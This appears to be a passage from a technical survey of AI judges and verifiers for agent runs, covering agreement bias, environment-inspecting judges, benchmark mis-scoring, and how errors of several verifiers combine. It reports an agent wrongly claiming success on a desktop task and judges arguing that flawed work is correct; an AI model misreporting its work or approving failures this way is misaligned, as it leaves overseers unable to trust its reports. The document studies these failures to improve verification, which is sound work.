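With the newer model, the older judges accepted fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones, so the Universal Verifier's advantage comes largely from its design. The Universal Verifier still rejects almost a third of successful runs.

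The evidence that the verifier seldom accepts a failure is stronger than the evidence that it judges as people do. Rosset and colleagues conclude that it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but the outside annotators had seen its verdict and reasoning before they settled on the labels used in the table. Against the labels they gave beforehand, the verifier's κ was 0.39, while the annotators' κ with each other was 0.57. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that they had at first considered successful. Its false positive rate was about the same with either set of labels, and was only 5% with the earlier ones.

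### Agreement bias and a two-step remedy

Andrade and colleagues tested 14 multimodal models, which read both text and images, as judges of about 1,300 agent runs. The runs came from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Depending on the model, the judges accepted between 80% and 96% of successful runs and between 22% and 66% of failed ones. Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to approve flawed work agreement bias. In one case, an agent had to buy the cheapest product with a certain attribute. It searched for the product and put the first result in the cart, without comparing prices or checking out. The judge produced an argument that this was correct.

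The usual ways of improving a judge helped only a little. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 47% of failures when it reasoned step by step, and 48% with a majority vote over eight verdicts. Voting cannot correct an error that the model makes in most of its samples, and panels of different models can also share errors. Allowing only "success" or "failure" as labels made the judge worse, and it recognised 36% of failures. Stronger models had less of the bias, but even GPT-5 accepted 22% of failed runs across the two benchmarks.

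The remedy they propose, self-grounded verification, takes two steps. First, the model sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then receives the full trajectory together with its own description, and gives a verdict:

description ~ P(description | task, opening screenshot)

verdict ~ P(verdict | task, trajectory, description)

The model sets its standards before it sees what the agent did, so it cannot adjust them to fit the agent's actions. For the same reason, the Universal Verifier writes its rubric before seeing the run. When Andrade and colleagues had the model produce both parts in one step, it tended to fit the description to the run, and the results were worse.

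GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most. The share of failures it recognised rose from 40% to 65%, and its accuracy rose from 60% to 74%. GPT-5 recognised 87% of failures, up from 78%, and its accuracy rose from 81% to 86%. But 13 of the 14 models accepted slightly fewer successes. Some of these rejections were defensible. For example, the benchmark's script might credit an agent that bought the first search result if it happened to be the cheapest, while the judge required evidence that the agent had checked the price against other results.

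Self-grounded verification also improved steering. An agent on VisualWebArena completed 45% of tasks alone and 46% with an ordinary judge. With self-grounded verification, it completed 54% but used 2.2 times as many tokens as it did alone. On OSWorld, the figures for another agent were 22%, 24% and 27%.

### Judges that inspect the environment

Better reasoning does not help a judge if the screenshots lack the evidence it needs. Shi and colleagues assembled 321 runs of desktop tasks and found that a judge could typically assess only 40 of them from the visible interface. Another 192 required it to inspect a file, such as an exported image, and 89 depended on hidden settings or other state. Their judge lists the conditions for success, then checks each one with tools, and counts a condition as met only if it finds explicit evidence. It agreed with the benchmark's scripts on 86.9% of the runs.

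In February 2026, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, introduced VAGEN, a judge that inspects the environment only when it has to. A model first summarises what the agent observed and did, leaving out its plans. The judge then works through three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

1. It reads the task, the summary and the final screenshot.
2. It retrieves earlier screenshots from the steps that seem relevant.
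3. It runs commands or operates the software itself to find out what the screenshots do not show.

One agent had to turn on Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode. It opened the right menu, but the menu closed as the agent clicked the switch, and the agent reported success. The screenshots did not show whether the click had worked. The judge noticed that a notification was still on the desktop, opened the menu, found the switch off and confirmed this with shell commands.

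Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with other judges on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. All the judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also carried out the tasks. VAGEN agreed with human labels on 92.9% of runs. A judge that read the full action history and the last 15 screenshots agreed on 84.7%, and an earlier judge that relied mainly on probing the environment agreed on 87.3%. Removing VAGEN's tools for interacting with the environment lowered its agreement with the benchmark's scripts from 83.1% to 78.5%.

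VAGEN's agreement with the scripts was almost ten points below its agreement with people because the scripts had rejected successful runs. Two annotators reviewed every run that the scripts had failed. One found 37 successes and the other found 35. They agreed on 34, about a fifth of the scripts' rejections. One agent had changed Chrome's language with a command, but the script checked for a change made through the menus. Another had correctly identified a photograph of Mount Hua and named the file "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the script's list of accepted names. In a third, more debatable case, the agent had added a spreadsheet column in position D, but the script checked only C. The annotators also reviewed every run that the scripts had passed and found no false acceptances.

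A judge that can operate the software can also damage the evidence or the user's files. Cui and colleagues recommend running the judge in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and giving it read-only access.

A model judge must also know what to look for. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to decide what to check and when to stop, and another to carry out the checks. In a task that required notes on every slide of a presentation, GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. A small judge that the researchers had trained to choose checks requested any slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to show that the task had failed. Across desktop, mobile and web tasks, training raised this judge's average agreement with the benchmarks' official outcomes from 69.6% to 74.1%, while GPT-5.4 without this training reached 68.1%. On desktop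 tasks alone, the two were almost equal, at 82.0% for the trained judge and 81.9% for GPT-5.4. Having the checks made more difference there than which judge chose them, since the trained judge reached only 74.1% without them.

### Who is wrong when a judge disagrees

When a judge disagrees with the official label, the error is often in the benchmark. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 16 of them the agent had succeeded, and in another seven the task was impossible or something outside the agent's control had blocked it. One task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. WebArena had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, mostly because it compared text too literally, while WorkArena, which checks database records, had no detectable errors in 24. The audit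 covered only recorded failures, so it could not detect failed runs that the benchmarks had marked as successes.

Screenshots helped auditors find these errors. Dong and colleagues used two models and two groups of people as auditors. The models identified 14 and 10 wrongly rejected successes with screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them. The auditors often disagreed. All four reviewed a set of 104 runs, which included every run on which the models had disagreed, and the share that each auditor considered mis-scored ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

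Human labels can be wrong too. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the outside annotators changed 34 of their outcome labels. They changed 31 of these from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters, and an annotator had been inclined to trust the result, but the list showed a cheaper car. The same annotator had also credited an agent for naming plausible parcel-shop services that appeared in none of the screenshots. In some of the 31 changes, the annotators may have deferred to the verifier's detailed argument, since they did not see an equally detailed case for the opposite verdict.

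Rosset and colleagues also had an expert recheck 30 runs that the human annotators of another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, had marked as successes. The expert rejected eight of them. In one, the agent was asked to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. Only one expert did the recheck, using the researchers' own guidelines, so the result does not establish an error rate for the benchmark.

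Even careful people disagree on some questions. The outside annotators' agreement had a κ of 0.57 on whether a run had succeeded, but only 0.45 on whether the agent had worked well. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled the types of error in agents' reasoning. Their agreement had a κ of 0.47, while a model's average κ with them was 0.54. On such questions, a developer who compares a judge with a single annotator will count some reasonable differences of opinion as the judge's mistakes.

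## How the errors of several verifiers combine

How well a set of verifiers performs depends on each verifier's error rates, the rule that combines their verdicts into one, and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose three verifiers each accept 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. We assume for now that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the probability of a mistake by another. If all three must accept, the true positive rate is 0.9³ and the false positive rate is 0.2³. If one acceptance is enough, a candidate fails only when all three reject it, so the rates are 1 − 0.1³ and 1 − 0.8³. A majority vote requires at least two acceptances, which happens with probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³ if each verifier accepts with probability x.

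| Rule | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Precision if 30% of candidates are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 90.0% | 20.0% | 65.9% |
| All three must accept | 72.9% | 0.8% | 97.5% |
| Any one may accept | 99.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 80.0% |

Requiring every verifier to accept a candidate lets very few wrong candidates through but rejects more than a quarter of the correct ones. Requiring only one verifier to accept lets through more of both. That rule suits verifiers that each recognise a different valid solution and almost never accept a wrong one. A majority vote accepts more correct candidates and fewer wrong ones than a single verifier does, because each verifier is right more than half the time on both kinds.

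A weighted vote gives some verifiers more influence than others. If errors are independent, the right weights follow from Bayes' rule. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by TPR/FPR, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). For the example verifier these factors are 4.5 and 1/8, so a candidate's chance of being correct rises from 30% to 66% after one acceptance and to 90% after two. If a verifier almost never rejects correct work, its rejection brings the odds close to zero and works as a veto. Weaver, a system built by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, estimates weights for many weak verifiers. The developer also sets the acceptance threshold, and raising it reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the curve of these trade-offs determines how accurate filtering can be on a given task.

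These calculations assume that all the verifiers look for the same faults, but specialised verifiers look for different ones. In the refund example, only a judge reading the conversation can detect that the agent never asked for confirmation. A majority vote of that judge, a database check and a policy rule would approve the refund by two to one, even though every verifier was right about its own requirement. This is another reason to require every check to pass for mandatory duties, as Cao and colleagues recommend. Even then, the chance of missing this fault is roughly the judge's own false positive rate, because error rates multiply into much smaller ones only when several verifiers can detect the same fault.

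Requiring every criterion to accept an output also rejects more correct work as the list of criteria grows. With 50 criteria that each accept correct work 99% of the time, only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of perfect outputs pass if errors are independent. For 95% to pass, each criterion would have to accept correct work 99.9% of the time. The developer could instead tolerate one failed criterion, which raises the share from 61% to 91%, but an output with one real fault could then pass too. If all 50 criteria must accept, the share of perfect outputs that pass also depends on how much the errors overlap, ranging from 50% when no two criteria reject the same output to 99% when they all reject the same ones.

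### The precision ceiling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances limit what repeated attempts can achieve, however much computing power is available, because a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. They let models retry short programming tasks until a program passed the benchmark's original tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of tests. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

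They also gave each correct program a reward of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computing cost nothing. Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty is high enough, it is best not to attempt the task.

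Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, turned this limit into an exact formula. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct. The formula uses two probabilities:

a = p · TPR, the chance that a candidate is correct and accepted

s = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR, the chance that a candidate is accepted

The system draws N candidates and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. The verifier rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, whichever one the system picks. The chance of submitting a correct answer is therefore

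S = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Iyengar's proof gives each candidate a random arrival time u between 0 and 1 and submits the first one that the verifier accepts, which amounts to the same random choice. A candidate arriving at time u wins with a correct answer if it is correct and accepted, and the verifier accepts none of the other N − 1 before it. The probability of this is a(1 − su)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding it up over all candidates and arrival times gives

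S = ∫₀¹ N · a · (1 − su)ᴺ⁻¹ du

which works out to the formula above. The same argument covers candidates from several generators, each with its own a and s.

As N grows, S approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. Take a generator that is right 30% of the time and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct work and 20% of incorrect work. Then a is 0.27, s is 0.41, and the ceiling is about 66%. With ten attempts, coverage is 97%, but the system submits a correct answer only about 66% of the time. With one attempt, it succeeds 27% of the time, compared with 30% without a verifier, because the verifier rejects some correct work and there is no other candidate to submit. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering a single attempt through a model judge lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%.

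Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analysed a system that keeps drawing candidates until the verifier accepts one. It needs 1/s draws on average, or about 2.4 in the example. Their result implies that filtering raises the share of correct answers by

p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / s

The gain is zero if the verifier accepts correct and wrong candidates equally often. It is also small when p is close to 0 or 1, unless the verifier accepts very few wrong candidates.

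The formula describes a single task, so a developer has to average it over tasks of different difficulty. It also assumes that the candidates for a task are independent, which near-duplicates are not. A verifier can repeat an error across a group of attempts, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that adding verifiers to a vote does not remove such errors.

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and found it higher for weaker models. Iyengar uses it to mean the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and found it higher for stronger models, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true. If a stronger model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. That share is about 12% for a weaker model that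 is right 10% of the time, even if only 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. When a developer changes the generator, a verifier that outputs a score may need only a new threshold. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two generators, but only 9 did once Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator.

### Mistakes that several verifiers share

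Suppose the developer adds another verifier with the same rates and requires both to accept. If their errors are independent, they both accept 81% of correct candidates and 4% of wrong ones, and the ceiling rises from 66% to about 90%. But some wrong answers are convincing, and one that fools a verifier may well fool another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two verifiers accept the same wrong candidate as

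P(both accept | wrong) = f₁f₂ + ρ · √(f₁(1 − f₁) · f₂(1 − f₂))

where f₁ and f₂ are their false positive rates and ρ is the correlation between their false acceptances. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the additional overlap from correlation. The total can never exceed the smaller of f₁ and f₂.

If both false positive rates are 0.2 and ρ is 0.375, then 10% of wrong candidates fool both verifiers, and the ceiling is about 78% instead of 90%. The table shows how often the system submits a correct answer, assuming that any two verifiers accept 81% of correct candidates:

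| Filter | Wrong candidates accepted | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 20% | 27% | 58% | 66% | 66% |
| Two, with independent errors | 4% | 24% | 64% | 86% | 90% |
| Two, with some shared errors | 10% | 24% | 60% | 76% | 78% |
| Two that accept the same wrong candidates | 20% | 24% | 54% | 63% | 63% |

In the last row, adding the second verifier does only harm, because it catches no extra mistakes and rejects more correct work. Correlation does reduce the number of correct candidates lost, because two verifiers that wrongly reject the same ones discard fewer in total.

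### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of nine AI judges provides. The judges were models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The test used 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

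Kohli recorded which judges were wrong on each item and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair. The number of effective votes is then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. If φ is 0, every judge contributes a full vote. If φ is 1, the whole panel is worth one. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Five judges already had 1.96 on average, and at this correlation no panel could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however large it was.

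All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. To measure how much this overlap reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated judges that kept their own error rates, estimated separately for items of different difficulty, but voted independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one. When all nine real judges agreed, they were right on 90.9% of items, but a unanimous answer from independent judges would almost never have been wrong.

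The panel was also hardly better than its best member, which was right on 71.8% of items. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a developer needs labelled examples to identify that judge. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI only to 72.2%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

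Some of the shared errors may be defensible answers, because people often disagree about these sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. A more serious limitation is that Kohli tested only language inference and choices between two responses. Judges of long agent runs may share more or fewer errors.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) found a similar lack of independence in judges of code, which is closer to agents' work. Seven judges from seven companies assessed 3,241 short programs without running them, and had 2.61 effective votes. Even when at least five of the seven agreed on a verdict, the panel accepted 39.1% of the wrong programs. The panel was right on 82.4% of all programs, and its best judge on 87.2%. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a model trained to combine nine verifiers'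 outputs scored 52.3%, while the best single verifier scored 59.3%. The weaker verifiers diluted the best one's signal, and there were too few training examples to learn a better combination.

Voting can work better when there are many ways to be wrong, because independent mistakes then rarely coincide. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) created test cases for programming tasks by running several models' programs on the same input and taking the most common output as correct. With eight programs, this output was right 94.7% of the time on an existing dataset, and on 87.3% of 150 newly generated tasks that people audited.

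### When more judge calls lower precision

A developer might expect that asking more judges and taking the majority can do no harm. Iyengar derived the condition under which it lowers precision. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false positive rates of a single call, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority of k calls. With unlimited attempts, precision approaches

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) · (F/T))

so for a given generator and task it depends only on the ratio F/T. Using k calls instead of one lowers the ceiling exactly when

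Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

In other words, more calls do harm when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

A majority vote makes the verdict that most calls would give more likely. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers are convincing, and each call accepts them with probability 0.75. The other 40% are obvious mistakes, which each call accepts with probability 0.05. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large vote accepts all the convincing ones, which make up 60%. Suppose every call accepts the same 90% of correct answers, so that voting doesn't change how many of them are accepted. If 40% of candidates are correct, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. In another example, each call accepts any correct answer with probability 0.6. A large vote then accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though the vote also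 accepts more wrong answers.

Iyengar tested the condition with verdicts from eight model judges, treating each call as a random choice among the eight. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the condition held for the pooled data. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems but hardly changed on average. The success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the extra calls were wasted but did little harm.

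The same judges behaved differently on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With nine calls, they accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with four attempts and by 4.8 points with 64. A developer cannot predict which pattern will apply, but can find out from a small labelled sample. Iyengar's budget planner uses such a sample to choose the number of calls.

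### Mixing model families and kinds of evidence

Combining judges from different model families reduced shared errors only slightly in Kohli's study, even though models from one family share much of their design and training. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges of the same family and 0.39 between judges of different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

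Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims. They read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% within families to 8.9% across them.

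Under the formula for shared acceptances, correlation accounted for only about half of them and the product of the two error rates for the rest, so lower correlation helped little. A less accurate partner from another family can therefore cancel the benefit of diversity. Shared acceptances ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer learns much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

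Lu and colleagues found that families also matter when a verifier judges the work of a related model. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, found a related effect that does not depend on family. The more a judge's mistakes resembled another model's, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation was about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions and 0.45 on mathematics problems.

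Using a different kind of evidence is a bigger change than using a different model. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the first 20% of each program's tests. This left the number of effective votes almost unchanged, at 2.57, but raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3%. The gain came entirely from the 16% of programs on which the judges had split four to three, because replacing one vote cannot change any other result. One of these programs correctly counted the n-digit numbers that begin or end with 1, but four judges rejected it, one of them because of its own faulty derivation. The program passed the partial tests, so the replacement vote reversed the verdict.

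The panel made 370 of its 569 errors on the other programs, and a single vote from the tests could not correct any of them. The partial tests alone were right on 87.6% of programs, more than any version of the panel. This comparison favours the tests because Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full set, so the partial tests could never reject a correct one. It still suggests that a verifier with better evidence should have a veto or the final decision, rather than one vote among seven.

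### Detecting shared errors

The most direct method is to collect wrong candidates from the generator, run all the verifiers on them and count how many pass the combined check. With 100 wrong candidates, the two verifiers in the earlier example would let about four through if their errors were independent and about ten if they overlapped as described. A small sample cannot establish a very low rate, because even if none of the 100 gets through, the true rate could still be about 3%.

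A raw count also does not separate shared blind spots from the general difficulty of a task. To correct for difficulty, Kuai and colleagues take each pair of models and estimate how hard a question is from the other models' failure rate, then how likely each of the two is to fail at that difficulty. They compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if errors were independent, and give more weight to failures on easy questions. They also measure whether both models choose the same wrong option more often than its general popularity would explain. Among 18 models from six families, they found significant links between the errors of models in the same family, and also between those of recent models from different developers, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

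Adjusting for similar errors improved the vote little beyond weighting judges by accuracy alone. Kuai and colleagues combined three judges on 500 held-out questions. A simple majority was 84.7% accurate, and weighting by accuracy alone raised this to 88.1%. Reducing the weight of any judge whose errors resembled those of the other judges or of the model under assessment gave 88.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a pair of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both, they share an error. The rate of shared false acceptances is at least as high as the frequency of such cases. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because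 their answers are then consistent. With an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, it revealed between 30% and 78% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. It detects fewer when the models rarely contradict themselves.

That minimum shows that shared errors exist, but most reviewers also need to know which accepted claims to recheck. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations to rank the claims that both had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on datasets seen in training, but only about 0.65 on new ones. A detector that used one model's activations did just as well, and ordinary probes trained to separate true claims from false ones reached 0.90 on familiar datasets. Comparing the two models gave no extra help in finding shared errors, so the best way to find them was to use a more accurate verifier.

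## Choosing among several attempts

When an agent can attempt a task several times, a developer can use verifiers to choose which attempt to submit. The benefit depends on how well the verifiers rank the attempts and how the developer divides a limited budget between making attempts and checking them. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and science questions with short answers, with less from software agents.

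### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection has four steps:

1. The generator produces N separate candidates for the same task.
2. Each verifier scores every candidate.
3. A rule combines each candidate's scores into one number.
4. The system submits the candidate with the highest number and breaks ties at random.

The precision ceiling in the previous section assumed a random choice among accepted candidates. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate instead can raise or lower that ceiling. Suppose again that 30% of candidates are correct, and that a verifier accepts 90% of those and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives a ceiling of 66%. Suppose the verifier also marks each accepted candidate as high or medium. If it marks half of all correct candidates as high but only 5% of all wrong ones, the ceiling rises to 81%, the share of high-scoring candidates that are correct. If it still marks half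 of the correct candidates as high but does the same for every wrong candidate it accepts, the ceiling falls to 52%.

Iyengar gives the success rate for any number of attempts. Let R(s) be the share of candidates with score s or lower. The best score among N candidates is s with probability R(s)ᴺ − R(s − 1)ᴺ, so

success rate = Σ [R(s)ᴺ − R(s − 1)ᴺ] · P(correct | score s)

In the favourable version of the example, ten attempts give a success rate of about 77%, while coverage is 97%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call this difference the generation-verification gap:

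gap = coverage − success rate after selection

The gap is 20 points here, but it can be much larger. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% with enough attempts, but its most common answer was correct only about 43% of the time. The gap can also exaggerate what a better verifier would achieve. For example, a hundred attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right letter by luck.

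### Counting approvals from specialised judges

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, tested whether adding specialised verifiers improves selection. Their aspect verifiers are ordinary language models, each prompted to check one thing or to check in one particular way. One prompt tells the model to go through a solution step by step and answer False at the first mathematical error, or True if it finds none. Similar prompts cover logic, facts and units. Six others check general correctness, for example by telling the model to explain the solution differently or to test edge cases. Using the ten prompts with each of two inexpensive models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, gave 20 verifiers.

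For each kind of task, the researchers chose the set of verifiers from the pool that gave the best average results across eight generators on 64 to 100 validation questions. They chose six for the mathematics dataset MATH, eight for the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, seven for the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 14 for the programming test HumanEval. The six for MATH included neither of the pool's two verifiers of mathematical correctness, so a verifier's label can be a poor guide to its usefulness.

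Each verifier's approval counts as one vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins. In one of the paper's examples, a unit-conversion verifier approved a wrong solution because the problem contained no units. Such an approval does little harm in selection, because a verifier that approves every candidate does not change their ranking.

The table shows some of the results, with 16 candidates per question:

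| Generator and dataset | One attempt | Aspect verifiers | Most common answer | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 52.7% | 66.0% | 59.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 68.0% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPQA Diamond | 38.0% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 68.3% | 76.3% | 77.3% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 94.0% | 92.0% | 95.0% | 92.0% |

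Accuracy usually rose as the researchers added verifiers, by up to 10 points for large generators and up to 20 for small ones. In some cases it fell before it rose, and later verifiers often added less. A varied set of verifiers usually did better than repeated calls to the best single verifier. With GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond, the varied set scored 50% and the repeated calls 42%, but with Gemini 1.5 Pro the repeated calls scored higher, at 55% to 49%. The test sets had only 100 to 300 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

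This early result comes from models that newer ones have long surpassed, and it covers short answers and small functions, not agents' runs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues later tried the method with a different judge model on four sets of questions. It averaged 71.6%, slightly less than the 72.2% they got by submitting the most common answer.

### Weighting verifiers with few labels

A simple vote gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found differences of roughly 30 points in accuracy between their best and worst verifiers. When the researchers used the correct answers to set the weights, a weighted combination beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. Such weights normally require many labelled examples, and they became much less accurate with labels for only 1% of the questions. Their system, Weaver, therefore infers most of what it needs from how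 often the verifiers agree.

Weaver begins by putting all scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Weaver then turns each score into an acceptance or a rejection. It uses a small labelled sample, normally about 1% of the questions, to set the thresholds and estimate the overall share of correct answers. In one test, average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed threshold of 0.5, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions, and 87.5% with labels for 5%.

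Next, Weaver discards verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. If between 20% and 80% of answers are correct, it drops any verifier whose acceptance rate is outside that range. If fewer than 20% are correct, it drops only verifiers that accept more than 80% of answers. If more than 80% are correct, it drops only verifiers that accept fewer than 20%. This raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Most of the gain came from GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%.

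Weaver then estimates each remaining verifier's true and false positive rates. It assumes that verifiers' errors are independent once we know whether an answer is correct. If so, two verifiers can agree more often than chance only because both respond to correctness. Let e be the share of answers that verifiers A and B both accept, minus the product of their separate acceptance rates. Then

e(A, B) = p(1 − p) · (TPR − FPR of A) · (TPR − FPR of B)

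where p is the share of correct answers. With a third verifier, C, we can solve for A alone:

(TPR − FPR of A)² = e(A, B) · e(A, C) / [e(B, C) · p(1 − p)]

Suppose half of the answers are correct, A accepts 55% of all answers and B accepts 50%. If their verdicts were independent, both would accept 27.5% of answers. They actually both accept 38%, so e(A, B) is 0.105. If e(A, C) is 0.0525 and e(B, C) is 0.045, the right-hand side is 0.49, so A's true and false positive rates differ by 0.7. Since A accepts 55% of answers, its true positive rate must be 90% and its false positive rate 20%. This calculation requires knowing p, but not labelling individual answers. The square root could also be −0.7, so the method must assume that most verifiers are better than chance.

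Dozens of verifiers form hundreds of such pairs, and Weaver searches for the rates that best fit them all. It uses these rates to weight the verdicts by Bayes' rule and submits the answer with the highest estimated probability of being correct.

### What the weights added

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver with 33 judges and reward models on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

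| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Average of ten top-ranked reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Plain average in the distillation experiments | 92.4% | 66.2% | 95.1% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
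| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver reduced the gap to about 4 points, while choosing the most common answer left a gap of almost 20. Its lead over plain averaging depends heavily on which average it is compared with. It beat the average of the ten reward models that ranked highest on a general leaderboard by 18.6 points. But the plain average in a later experiment came within about 2.5 points of Weaver and was slightly better on MMLU College. Most of the improvement over a single answer was therefore possible without weights. The weights helped most on GPQA Diamond.

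Combining different verifiers helped more than repeating one. On GPQA Diamond, the most accurate reward model reached 58.4%. Combining its scores from five different prompts lowered this to 55.3%, while combining the five most accurate reward models raised it to 64.1%. The researchers needed the correct answers to identify the most accurate models.

The gap between Weaver's score and coverage was larger with weaker models. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the generator and only small verifiers, Weaver scored 70.0% on average, while coverage was 97.4%.

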